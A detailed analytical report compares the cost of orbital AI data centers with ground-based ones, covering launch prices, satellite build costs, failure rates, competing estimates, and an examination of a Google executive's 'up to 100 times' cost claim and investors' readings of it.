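At $3,600 per kilogram, launching a gigawatt of AI1s would cost about twice as much as the computers inside them, but at $200 per kilogram it would cost about a ninth as much as the computers. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) uses Musk's figures of 100 watts per kilogram and $200 per kilogram to calculate a launch cost of $2 per watt, or $2 billion per gigawatt, which is small compared with the price of a data center on Earth.

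Analysts disagree even about what a launch costs today, partly because they confuse the price a customer pays with the operator's own cost. The Economist's *Crunching the numbers* (2026) gives prices of $3,400 per kilogram on Falcon 9 and $1,500 on the larger Falcon Heavy, and estimates that SpaceX's own cost is about a quarter of those prices, or roughly $850 and $375. The consultancy Bain & Company uses $600 for Falcon 9, which makes sense only as a cost. SpaceX would launch its own AI satellites at cost, while a competitor such as Starcloud has to pay the launch price, so SpaceX could reach cost parity with computing on Earth years before its customers do.

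How much Starship lowers the cost depends mostly on how many times each rocket flies. Forethought assumes a Starship costs $90 million to build. The last column shows Forethought's results recalculated for a payload of 100 tons, which is what SpaceX expects from the version now flying.

| How often SpaceX flies each stage | Cost per flight | Forethought's cost per kg (150–180 tons) | Cost per kg at 100 tons |
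|---|---|---|---|
| Booster 10 times, ship once | $41 million | $228 | $410 |
| Both 10 times | $14 million | $93 | $140 |
| Both 25 times | $7.6 million | $51 | $76 |
| Both 100 times | $2.9 million | $19 | $29 |

Starship still costs far more than this. Flight 14 carried about 52 tons and lost both stages, so by Forethought's figures it cost about $1,800 per kilogram, more than the price per kilogram on a Falcon Heavy. But most of the possible saving comes from the first ten flights of each vehicle. Flying a Starship ten times instead of once cuts the cost of an AI1 launch to about $2 per watt, and flying it a hundred times saves only another $1.60.

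The usual threshold for orbital computing is a launch price of $200 per kilogram. It comes from Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google, who compared the cost of launching a satellite with the cost of electricity for data centers on Earth. They used a Starlink V2 Mini, which weighs about 20.5 kilograms per kilowatt and lasts five years. Launching it costs about $14,700 per kilowatt per year of service at $3,600 per kilogram, and about $810 at $200 per kilogram. US data centers pay $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt per year for electricity. AI1 is lighter for its power, so launching it at $200 per kilogram would cost about $570 per kilowatt per year. The comparison leaves out the cost of building the satellite, and the engineers say it is not a full economic study.

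They expect $200 per kilogram by about 2035. SpaceX's prices have fallen by about 20% each time the total mass it has launched doubled. Falcon Heavy started at about $1,800 per kilogram, when that total was about 400 tons. Reaching $200 would take nearly ten more doublings, to a total of about 370,000 tons, which is enough for roughly 26 gigawatts of AI1s. But the price customers pay has already stopped following this trend. SpaceX launched about 7,400 tons between 2023 and May 2026, which should have lowered the price to about $700. SpaceX has little competition, so it hasn't needed to pass on its savings.

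### The satellite

A cheap launch doesn't help much if the satellite is expensive. Andrew McCalip, an engineer at the space start-up Varda, built an online calculator that compares the cost of one gigawatt in orbit with one on Earth over five years, excluding the cost of the chips. According to *Crunching the numbers*, his starting assumptions give $51.1 billion for orbit and $15.9 billion for Earth. He assumes a launch price of $500 per kilogram and 37 watts per kilogram of satellite, which puts the launch at about $13.50 per watt, well below the $22 per watt he assumes for building the satellite.

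Philip Johnston of Starcloud expects his satellites to cost less than $5 per watt, excluding GPUs, and to provide 70 watts per kilogram. With those two figures, McCalip's calculator gives a cost of $16.7 billion for computing in orbit, 5% more than on Earth. If the launch price also falls to $200 per kilogram, the cost in orbit drops to $12.1 billion, which is less than on Earth.

Five dollars per watt looks very low. At 70 watts per kilogram, it means building a satellite for $350 per kilogram. McCalip's figures work out to about $810 per kilogram for Starlink satellites, which SpaceX already mass-produces. AI satellites can leave out Starlink's expensive antennas but need large radiators. At Starlink's cost per kilogram, AI1 would cost about $11.60 per watt, or $1.7 million per satellite, without the computer.

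*Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) instead calculates how much an operator can afford to spend on a satellite. Slava Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, assumes that the satellite weighs 40 kilograms per kilowatt and that ground infrastructure costs $10 to $40 per watt. To match that cost, the operator can spend only $250 to $1,000 per kilogram on building and launching the satellite combined. At AI1's promised weight of 14.3 kilograms per kilowatt, the limit rises to $700 to $2,800 per kilogram.

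An AI1 that cost $810 per kilogram to build and $200 per kilogram to launch would therefore be within Turyshev's range. It would cost about $14.50 per watt in orbit, compared with the $12 to $15 per watt that Nishball and colleagues estimate for a grid-connected site on Earth. The purchase prices could be close if SpaceX meets its weight target.

### Lifetime, failures and financing

Even if the purchase prices matched, the satellite would cost more over time, because it lasts about five years and the building at least fifteen. Over fifteen years, an operator would spend $43.50 per watt on three satellites at $14.50 each, compared with $12 to $15 per watt on one building.

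The satellite's short life explains much of the gap in SemiAnalysis's figures. The satellite and launch cost eight times as much as the building upfront, but 17 times as much per hour. If investors accepted the same return as on Earth, the hourly cost would fall from $6.29 to about $5.70. If the satellite also lasted fifteen years, the cost would fall to about $2.90.

A reader who commented on Forethought's report suggested replacing only the computer and keeping the rest of the satellite in orbit, since parts such as radiators hardly wear out. Turyshev also studied this option, and Tomaswick (2026), in *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?*, reports that it would cut the weight of replacement launches by 43% but the cost of each calculation by only 10%, because the new processors and memory are so expensive. Replacing just the processors would make each calculation cost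 15% more than replacing the whole computer, because the old memory and networking would slow the new processors down.

When a satellite fails, the working chips on board are lost too. The consultancy BCG estimates that a megawatt of computing costs $660 million to $750 million over 20 years in orbit, compared with $230 million to $300 million on Earth. GPUs make up about half of the orbital figure, so they alone would cost more than everything in a data center on Earth. Replacing chips lost in satellite failures presumably accounts for the difference. In BCG's five- to ten-year forecast, computing in orbit costs 1.8 times as much as on Earth if 30% of satellites fail, and 1.5 times as much if 10% do.

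The next table shows SemiAnalysis's calculation with its assumptions changed step by step. Each row keeps the changes above it unless it replaces them. The ground cost stays at $2.37, or $2.49 after accounting for failures.

| Assumptions for orbit | Cost per GPU per hour | Compared with Earth | After failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | $8.64 | 3.6 times | 4.4 times |
| Launch at $200 per kg | $5.82 | 2.5 times | 3.0 times |
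| AI1's specific power, at Starlink's building cost per kg | $3.26 | 1.4 times | 1.7 times |
| Satellite at $5 per watt | $2.85 | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Earth's financing rate, and ground control shared among many satellites | $2.39 | 1.0 times | 1.2 times |

If only launches got cheaper, computing in orbit would still cost two and a half times as much as on Earth. Even in the last row, where satellites and launches are about as cheap as anyone in the industry hopes, orbit still costs about 20% more because of dead chips. That gap could turn out to be smaller. Johnston says Starcloud's GPU has worked better in space than the company expected, but he hasn't published the figures.

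### The estimates side by side

Some estimates of the cost of computing in orbit relative to Earth include the chips, and others leave them out. In SemiAnalysis's figures, orbit costs 3.6 times as much as Earth with computers included and about 12 times as much without them. The ratio is lower with computers included because the same expensive chips are added to both sides. Even 12 times is far below the 100 times that Google's energy chief mentioned.

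The table adds Forethought's chip cost of $25.6 billion per gigawatt to estimates that left chips out. A dash means the source gives too little information to calculate the figure.

| Estimate | Launch per kg | Specific power; satellite cost | Orbit ÷ Earth, no chips | Orbit ÷ Earth, with chips | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nishball and colleagues, 2026 | $1,400–1,800 | about 30 W/kg; $49/W | 12 | 3.6 | about 2040 |
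| BCG, today | $1,500 | 50 W/kg; – | – | 2.5–3 | not this decade |
| McCalip, starting assumptions | $500 | 37 W/kg; $22/W | 3.2 | 1.8 | no date |
| McCalip, Starcloud's assumptions | $200 | 70 W/kg; $5/W | 0.8 | 0.9 | no date |
| Bain & Company, today | $600 | about 43 W/kg; – | – | 1.5 | mid-2030s |
| Forethought, conservative | $250 | – | 1.9 | 1.3 | |
| Forethought, middle case | $100 | – | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2029–2031 |
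| Turyshev | $100 | – | – | 1.2–1.3 | if power costs 25 cents/kWh |

Futurum Group's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* (2026), which summarizes an interview with its analyst Brendan Burke, gives a higher estimate. Excluding chips, Burke puts the cost at $75 per watt in orbit and $17 on Earth. With chips included, orbit costs about 2.4 times as much as Earth. He says launch accounts for most of the $75, but his inputs of $1,400 per kilogram and 40 watts per kilogram give a launch cost of only $35 per watt. Adding $22 for the satellite brings the total to $57, which leaves $18 unexplained.

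Burke argues that computing on Earth is getting more expensive, because Nvidia's most complex future systems may cost $100 per watt. But that figure appears to include the chips, and his $75 for orbit does not. If a complete system on Earth costs $100 per watt, including $17 for the site, the same chips in orbit would cost $158 in total. The extra $58 is a smaller percentage of the total when chips are expensive, but the company still has to pay it.

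Bain's estimate that computing in orbit costs only 50% more than on Earth today is also hard to accept. It depends on a launch cost of $600 per kilogram, which only SpaceX could get. Bain says launching a 100-megawatt system at that rate would cost more than the computers in it, but its estimate of 1,000 Falcon 9 flights per gigawatt implies a launch cost of about $14 per watt, roughly half the price of the computers.

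Forethought's middle case is the most favorable forecast from a group with no obvious stake in the result. It leaves $9.40 per watt for the satellite, the launch and hardware lost to failures. McCalip thinks a Starlink satellite costs more than twice that per watt to build, not counting launch. A more expensive satellite would make Forethought's parity date later.

Most of the others have a commercial interest in the question. Google is developing orbital computing, and Starcloud needs investors and customers for it. SemiAnalysis sells access to its cost model, the *Space Datacenter TCO Model*, which gives it a reason to present the question as open, though its published estimate is among the least favorable to orbit. Bain and BCG advise companies that might invest, and Futurum discloses that it works for many technology companies, including ones it discusses. McCalip's employer is a space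 company, but his starting assumptions heavily disfavor orbit. Turyshev works for a NASA laboratory.

Launch price explains little of the disagreement among forecasts that assume cheap launches. Turyshev and Forethought both use $100 per kilogram, but Turyshev finds orbit 19% to 29% more expensive and Forethought finds it 7% cheaper than a data center on the grid. The gap more likely comes from the satellite's weight and building cost, how long it lasts and how many chips fail. SpaceX knows the weight and building cost better than anyone outside the company, but nobody will know the chip failure rate until many AI satellites have spent years in orbit.

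### Could costs match by the end of 2028?

None of these estimates puts cost parity before the end of 2028. Forethought's is the earliest, at three to five years from May 2026 if Starship stays on schedule. Even in SemiAnalysis's "Elon Musk case", in which new data center capacity on Earth peaks in 2028 and Musk's chip plant succeeds, costs come close to parity only in the early 2030s.

The best argument for 2028 combines SpaceX's own launch cost with Starcloud's satellite figures. McCalip's calculator puts the cost of computing in orbit within 5% of the cost on Earth if launch costs $500 per kilogram, and SpaceX could launch for about $410 per kilogram by reusing only the booster. Musk would then not need to reuse the ship rapidly, but he would need the first version of AI1 to reach 70 watts per kilogram and cost $5 per watt, less than half what it would cost at Starlink's price per kilogram.

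That is a lot to expect from a satellite that may first fly in late 2027. Manufacturers usually lower costs by making a product in large numbers and fixing what goes wrong, and SpaceX would have about a year to do that.

Reuse also takes time to develop. SpaceX first flew a used Falcon booster in March 2017, and no booster made its tenth flight until May 2021. Starship could reach ten flights faster because SpaceX has learned from Falcon, but SpaceX has not yet flown the same ship twice.

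Higher electricity prices on Earth could also make the two costs equal. Tomaswick reports that, in Turyshev's analysis, costs match at a launch price of $100 per kilogram if electricity costs about 25 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is more than three times what industrial data centers pay in Texas, and above the roughly 21 cents they pay in California. Under SemiAnalysis's assumptions about power use, an increase from 8 to 25 cents adds about $8 per watt over five years, enough to close a gap of about 20%. But a company facing such a price could build in another state or generate its own power for 11 to 17 cents.

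### Paying more to start sooner

Computing in orbit doesn't have to be cheaper than computing on Earth if it is available sooner. Johnston argues this in McKinsey's *The case for data centers in space*, saying that the main limit on Earth is how fast companies can build new energy infrastructure. Some large solar projects wait years for permits. He has an obvious interest in the argument, but speed is valuable. Nishball and colleagues estimate that opening a 200-megawatt site six months early is worth $400 million to $500 million. At that rate, starting a gigawatt of capacity a year early would be worth $4 billion to $5 billion.

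The value of starting sooner depends on the rent for computing and on whether the company has already bought its chips. Suppose a company can start a gigawatt in orbit now or on the ground in a year. SemiAnalysis puts typical revenue at $12 billion to $13 billion a year per gigawatt, while Google's contract with SpaceX pays about $40 billion. SemiAnalysis estimates that a gigawatt on the ground costs about $11 billion a year, including about $1 billion to run it. By waiting, a company loses only a year's profit if it hasn't bought its chips, but nearly all the year's revenue if it has chips sitting idle, because it has already paid for them.

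| Revenue per gigawatt per year | Value of starting a year early, chips not yet bought | Value of starting a year early, chips sitting idle |
|---|---|---|
| $12.5 billion | $1.6 billion | $11.5 billion |
| $40 billion | $29 billion | $39 billion |

A gigawatt of computing would cost about $89 billion more in orbit than on Earth at SemiAnalysis's 2026 prices, $35 billion more with McCalip's starting assumptions, or $11 billion more in Forethought's conservative case. No company would pay an extra $89 billion to start a year earlier. At the rent Google pays, starting a year earlier would easily justify an extra $11 billion, and would just about justify $35 billion for a company with idle chips. At ordinary rents, it would justify the $11 billion only if the chips were already idle.

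In theory, the case for orbit is strongest when chips are sitting idle because a ground site isn't ready, but boards bought for a ground site don't fit the satellite. A company that is still ordering its chips can either choose orbit or delay the order until its ground site is ready, although in a shortage it might lose its place in the queue by waiting.

The company also pays the extra cost again with every new generation of satellites, but it gets the head start only once. It has to replace its satellites after five years, when a competitor who waited for a ground site will have been running at lower cost for four years. The high rent may also be gone by then if computing is plentiful.

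Companies can also pay to get power sooner on Earth. Nishball and colleagues estimate that a site with its own power plant costs $15 to $20 per watt, compared with $12 to $15 on the grid. Avoiding the wait for a grid connection therefore adds at most $8 billion per gigawatt, and the power plant lasts much longer than a satellite. They compare the power shortage to old fears about "peak oil". As easy oil ran out, higher prices made harder sources worth developing. Data center builders can likewise move from the grid to converted Bitcoin mines, then to their own turbines, and then to new factories for turbines and transformers. Orbit becomes attractive only after those options run out or become very expensive.

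Some customers would pay extra for other reasons, such as keeping government data off foreign networks or processing satellite images in orbit. BCG expects these uses, along with computing that doesn't need an immediate answer, to give orbit 10% to 15% of the AI data center market by 2040. For Musk's forecast to be right, orbit would have to account for more than half of new capacity by 2028.

SpaceX could choose to launch satellites at a loss. Forethought sees a good strategic reason to do so, because SpaceX may be the only company with cheap, heavy launches for several years and could use that time to secure orbits and customers. But the losses would come on top of the bill for chips. The world will probably be adding 2 to 3.5 gigawatts a month on the ground in late 2028, and at Forethought's price, the computers needed to match that would cost $51 billion to $90 billion a month. By comparison,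 SpaceX plans to spend $35 billion to $40 billion on all its buildings and equipment in the last three months of 2026.

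## What Google's energy chief said, and what "up to 100 times" can mean

In late October 2026, Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's global head of data center energy, said that a data center in orbit could cost up to 100 times as much as one on the ground. Independent estimates are far lower. SemiAnalysis's estimate, among the least favorable to orbit, is 4.4 times the cost on the ground, including chips and failures.

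Corio was speaking in Napa Valley, California, at a summit for women in technology, media and finance organized by The Information, a technology news outlet. She advised the industry, "Let's explore all the terrestrial options before we go extraterrestrial", according to TechRadar, which has the fullest account. 界面's *谷歌高管：太空数据中心成本最高或为地面设施100倍* (2026) reports that she also said maintaining and upgrading equipment would be harder in orbit.

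More broadly, she argued that the United States has enough power and that permits and grid connection studies are what delay data centers on Earth. She blamed much of the local backlash on newer, less experienced developers. She said Google pays in advance for grid upgrades over 15 to 20 years in more than nine states, posts bonds to cover restoring its sites, and no longer uses nondisclosure agreements with local governments. TechRadar objects that established companies such as Oracle have also met local resistance. Good behavior also wouldn't protect Google from a statewide moratorium, which would apply to every developer.

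A country can have enough power but too few places to connect to the grid. The Information describes a site in Hereford, Texas, where the energy developer Intersect has secured a one-gigawatt grid connection. Alphabet, Google's parent company, agreed to buy Intersect in December 2025. Many renewable energy projects can't get such a connection, and no more will be available until new transmission lines are ready, years from now. Corio and Musk therefore agree that building on Earth is slow. But if she is right about the cause, faster permits and studies would fix much of the problem without moving computing into orbit.

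### Was she answering Musk?

Corio spoke before Musk posted his October forecast, so she can't have been answering it. allai.events' *The Information’s 2026 WTF Summit* dates the event to October 27 and 28, and Musk posted no earlier than the evening of October 30. Musk doesn't seem to have been answering her either, since he was replying to Shaun Maguire's model of SpaceX's revenue. The press put the two statements together afterward, as TechRadar did on November 8. Corio may have had Musk's earlier claims in mind, since he had been promoting orbital computing all year, but her reported advice was to the industry in general.

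Neither Musk nor SpaceX appears to have replied to her in public, but Musk had already answered a milder form of the objection. According to R&D World, an interviewer pointed out to him that energy is only 10% to 15% of the total cost of owning a data center. The rest is mostly processors, which are harder to service in orbit. Musk replied that chip output is climbing while electricity output outside China is roughly flat, so the only way to keep growing is to use solar power in orbit. He said people who plan to expand on Earth were about to get "a hard lesson in hardware".

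That reply is about whether power will be available, and it leaves the cost objection mostly unanswered. Corio also rejects its premise because she thinks the electricity exists.

Google does not appear to have published a calculation behind Corio's figure. TechRadar gives none, and The Information's *Google Energy Chief* introduces the number as "a reality check" from a company with its own test satellite. Free Press Journal's *Space-Based Data Centres Could Cost Up To 100 Times More* attributes the phrase "reality check" to Corio, but in The Information's article it is the reporter's. Reports also differ on what would cost up to 100 times as much. The Information refers only to cost, while Free Press Journal and 星島日報's *太空數據中心成本 「最高可達地面100倍 」* (2026) specify the cost of building. The interpretations below are inferences from public numbers, and Corio may have reached her figure another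 way.

### What would have to cost 100 times as much

Suppose a data center on the ground costs $50 per watt, with $35 going to chips and $15 to the building and other equipment. A data center in orbit that cost 100 times as much in total would cost $5,000 per watt. The chips would still cost about $35, because both sites would use much the same ones. That leaves about $4,965 per watt for the satellite and its launch, or 331 times the $15 spent on the building and other equipment on Earth.

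No plausible satellite would cost $4,965 per watt. SpaceX says AI1 will provide 70 watts of computing per kilogram, so at that rate, building and launching it would cost about $348,000 per kilogram. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, the Google engineers behind Project Suncatcher's founding paper, put the price of a Falcon 9 launch at $3,600 per kilogram. Falcon 1, SpaceX's first rocket, cost at least $30,000 per kilogram, adjusted for inflation. Even at that price, launching AI1 would cost about $430 per watt.

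Even yearly satellite failures would not make computing in orbit cost 100 times as much as on the ground. At Falcon 9's launch price and Starlink's building cost of about $810 per kilogram, AI1 would cost $63 per watt, or $98 with its chips. If every satellite failed after a year and SpaceX replaced it, chips included, five years of service would cost $490 per watt, about ten times the cost on the ground.

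It is much easier to believe that one part of the bill is 100 times higher. If only that part changes and everything else costs the same as on Earth, then:

total cost in orbit ÷ total cost on Earth = 1 + 99 × that part's share of the cost on Earth

| What costs 100 times as much | Share of the cost on Earth | Total cost in orbit compared with Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 100 times |
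| Everything except chips | 30% | 31 times |
| Electricity | 10–15% | 11–16 times |
| Upkeep, without electricity | about 1% | about 2 times |

The 30% comes from the example above, and the electricity share comes from R&D World. The upkeep share comes from SemiAnalysis's estimate for Earth, in which running costs other than electricity make up about 3 cents of the $2.37 hourly cost of computing.

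The upkeep row is relevant because Free Press Journal connects Corio's remark with Brandon Lucia's comment to NPR that upkeep in space is 10, or maybe 100, times harder. The two figures match, but technicians are a small part of a data center's costs, so even a hundredfold increase in technician costs would only about double the total.

Reading the figure as the cost of electricity fits Corio's job best, since she buys electricity for Google. If she meant that power alone could cost 100 times as much in orbit, the total cost would be somewhat above the highest estimates from other sources. Space Capital (2026), an investor's blog, says a large orbital data center costs roughly eight to ten times as much as one on Earth at today's launch prices.

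### Where a ratio near 100 does appear

Figures in Google's own paper give a ratio of about 100. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculated the yearly cost of launching a kilowatt on the Starlink V2 Mini and on three older types of satellite. The table divides their figures by the $570 to $3,000 a year that a kilowatt of electricity costs US data centers. It adds AI1, using SpaceX's promised weight and a five-year life.

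| Satellite | Weight per kilowatt (kg) | Launch cost per kilowatt per year, at $3,600 per kg | Multiple of the cost of electricity on Earth | The same multiple at $200 per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OneWeb | 188 | $135,800 | 45–238 | 2.5–13 |
| Iridium | 430 | $124,600 | 42–219 | 2.3–12 |
| Starlink V1 | 37 | $26,600 | 9–47 | 0.5–2.6 |
| Starlink V2 Mini | 21 | $14,700 | 5–26 | 0.3–1.4 |
| AI1 | 14 | $10,300 | 3–18 | 0.2–1.0 |

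For OneWeb, the ratio is exactly 100 if electricity for the data center on Earth costs $1,358 per kilowatt per year. That is about 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, an ordinary American price, assuming cooling and other equipment add a quarter to what the computers use. Someone at Google could therefore easily have come up with "up to 100 times" by comparing the cost of power on an older type of satellite with the company's electricity bill.

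This would be a poor way to estimate the cost of an AI data center. OneWeb and Iridium are communications networks, and their designers were not trying to maximize power per kilogram. AI1 should weigh about a thirteenth as much per kilowatt as a OneWeb satellite. The comparison also leaves out the cost of building the satellite.

A test satellite could also cost 100 times as much per watt as a data center on Earth, even with all costs counted. Google's prototype generates up to one kilowatt, so at $5,000 per watt the whole satellite would cost $5 million. Google hasn't said what it spent. If the prototype weighs 200 kilograms and SpaceX charged roughly $7,000 per kilogram on a shared flight, the launch cost about $1.4 million. Designing and building a one-off satellite the size of a refrigerator could easily cost the remaining $3.6 million. Useful computing would cost even more, because the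 satellite can run its chips only in short sessions.

Nearly all of that cost would come from making only one copy. The company has to design and test a prototype whether it then builds one copy or ten thousand, so the prototype's cost per watt is almost useless for estimating a fleet's.

The words "up to" make 100 times the top of a range, and since Corio gave no bottom, her statement is compatible with almost every published estimate. She most likely meant either the cost of energy or satellites like those flying today. If she meant the total cost of a mass-produced fleet, the number is almost certainly wrong.

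### Chanos's $5 trillion

Investors took the figure more literally. Jim Chanos, who is known for short selling (borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price), read Corio's statement as $5 trillion per gigawatt, according to TechRadar. He wrote on X that the gap between her view and the estimates of SpaceX's management and supporters "should give pause to anyone trying to model this business out."

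Chanos must have multiplied a ground cost of $50 billion per gigawatt by 100. Fifty billion dollars is a reasonable starting point, but Futurum Group cites an Nvidia figure of $100 billion per gigawatt for the most complex future systems. Using that figure would double his result to $10 trillion without any change to the satellites.

More seriously, Chanos treated the top of an unexplained range as an estimate of total cost. Webull reports that the energy research firm Wood Mackenzie puts a one-gigawatt orbital data center at about $170 billion, or three times the cost on Earth. Chanos's figure of $5 trillion is about 29 times as high. Webull also cites a much gloomier commentator, Peter Zeihan, who thinks the radiators alone would cost $250 billion, still only a twentieth of Chanos's figure. He thinks they would cover tens of square kilometers, which is far too much, since AI1 satellites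 would need a little over one square kilometer of radiator per gigawatt.

At Chanos's price, SpaceX's target of launching 100 gigawatts a year would cost $500 trillion annually, roughly four times the output of the world economy. If his price were correct, the business would make no economic sense, and Google would have had no reason to put even a prototype into orbit.

Chanos had made a better case in June, before SpaceX went public. 董 reports in *查诺斯质疑SpaceX估值* that Chanos told a New York conference the offering valued SpaceX at about 90 times its yearly revenue, while Tesla traded at about 14 times. He thought Starlink and the other existing businesses might be worth several hundred billion dollars, and that the remaining $1.5 trillion or so depended on plans such as factories on the Moon and data centers in space. He accepted that orbital data centers were technically feasible, but said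 launch costs, maintenance, insurance and the need for a lot of spare equipment were serious obstacles.

None of those points depends on a factor of 100. Chanos had not announced a bet against the shares at that time, though an investor with his reputation benefits when his warnings come true. 凤凰网 reports that he mocked Starship's test flights for not trying to reach a full orbit, but Starship has since reached orbit twice.

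### TIKR's century

Johnsen, SpaceX's finance chief, claimed that new computing on the ground pays for itself in under a year at current rents. The stock research site TIKR used that claim to calculate that computing in orbit would take up to a century to pay for itself if it cost 100 times as much and earned the same rent. At ten times the cost, it would take about a decade.

The arithmetic is right, but it depends heavily on Johnsen's claim, which may cover only the chips. One check is SpaceX's contract with Google, under which Google pays about $40 per watt per year. At that rent, chips that cost $35 per watt pay for themselves in about eleven months, while a complete data center at $50 per watt takes fifteen months. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for roughly 325,000 GPUs. That is less than half what Google pays per GPU, so Google's rent is a generous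 assumption.

The table below uses Google's rent and the $12.50 per watt per year that SemiAnalysis considers typical. It leaves out running costs, which would lengthen every payback period.

| Cost in orbit compared with Earth | Cost per watt | Years to pay back at $40 per watt per year | Years to pay back at $12.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | $50 | 1.3 | 4 |
| 3 times | $150 | 3.8 | 12 |
| 10 times | $500 | 12.5 | 40 |
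| 100 times | $5,000 | 125 | 400 |

An AI satellite should last about five years. In that time it would earn $200 per watt at Google's rent, or $62.50 at the typical one. To break even, an orbital data center could cost at most 4 times as much as one on Earth if rents stay very high, and 1.25 times as much if they don't. At ten times the cost it would lose money at either rent, so whether the true figure is 10 or 100 makes no difference to an investor. At three times the cost, which is Wood Mackenzie's estimate, it would make a small profit at Google's rent and a large loss at the typical one.

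### Does Corio contradict Google's own research?

Google has been cautious about orbital computing despite its prototype. It calls Project Suncatcher a moonshot. When it announced the project in November 2025, its leader, Travis Beals, said that "as with all the moonshots, there's no certainty", according to Semafor. Semafor also reported that his team thought the idea could become economical by 2035. Quartz reports that Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and Alphabet, told Fox News that space would seem a more normal place for data centers in "a decade or so".

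On October 1, 2026, the day the prototype launched, Beals told NPR that he did not expect computing in orbit to become cheaper than computing on Earth within the next five years, or before late 2031. That is nearly three years after the date by which Musk expects orbit to be the cheapest place for AI. Beals's view deserves more weight than Corio's figure because he leads the project, gave a date that people can check, and had reason to sound optimistic on launch day.

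Corio contradicts this research only if she meant a mature fleet. 界面 reports her remark alongside a statement that Google's researchers expect the cost of computing in space to approach the cost on the ground around 2035, if launches cost $200 per kilogram or less. That statement is broader than the paper, which compares only launch costs with electricity costs. But even the broader forecast would be compatible with a ratio of 100 today, as the OneWeb example shows. Cutting the launch price from $3,600 to $200 per kilogram lowers the ratio from 100 to 5.5, and also replacing OneWeb's design with that of a Starlink V2 Mini lowers it to 0.6. On these numbers, both Google employees could be right about energy costs, one about the present and the other about the 2030s.

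The optimistic half of that comparison depends on Starship. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that launching the planned fourth version would cost SpaceX about $460 per kilogram if no parts were reused, no more than $60 if each part flew ten times, and no more than $15 if each flew a hundred times. With ten flights per part, customers would pay less than $250 per kilogram even if SpaceX kept a 75% profit margin, the highest that outsiders attribute to it. In a slower case, with about 70% less mass launched, the price would fall to about $300 per kilogram by the mid-2030s. At that price, launching a Starlink V2 Mini would cost about $1,200 a year per kilowatt of its power, which is within the range that American data centers pay for electricity.

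Google also has money at stake, and its interests don't all favor the same side. Alphabet owned 6.11% of SpaceX at the end of 2025, according to a Bloomberg report that TechRadar cites. SpaceX has since issued new shares to buy xAI and to go public. If Alphabet has not bought or sold shares since then, its stake has probably shrunk to a little under 5%, worth about $85 billion at the $1.8 trillion market value that TechRadar gives. Google is also one of SpaceX's largest computing customers, and it has reportedly discussed having SpaceX launch future Suncatcher satellites.

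Corio's remark could lower the value of an $85 billion investment, so it is unlikely to be a sales tactic. But Google also competes with SpaceX in both AI and orbital computing, and Corio's own work is on the ground. Pichai expected Google to invest $180 billion to $190 billion in 2026, Free Press Journal reports, and nearly all the data centers it is paying for are on Earth. Corio has to find power for them, which gives her good reason to tell the industry that there is still room to build on Earth. She also knows what Google's power and buildings cost better than almost anyone, but her job gives her no special knowledge of the other half of the ratio, what a satellite will cost in 2029.

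### Other skeptics

Other prominent people share her doubts but don't cite her number. Earlier in 2026, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called orbital data centers "ridiculous" under current conditions, TechRadar reports. Masayoshi Son of SoftBank considers them of little use because the electricity they save is a small part of the total cost. Both men have invested heavily in data centers on the ground, and Altman's company competes directly with Musk's. SemiAnalysis's figures nevertheless support Son's argument.

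Amazon founder Jeff Bezos doubts only Musk's schedule, though he has more reason than Altman or Son to want Musk to be right. Amazon builds many data centers on Earth, but Bezos also owns the rocket company Blue Origin, which would gain a huge market if computing moved to orbit. He called Musk's estimate of two to three years "a little ambitious", Briefs reports. He thinks orbital data centers will need about 20 years to beat those on the ground on cost, according to 凤凰网.
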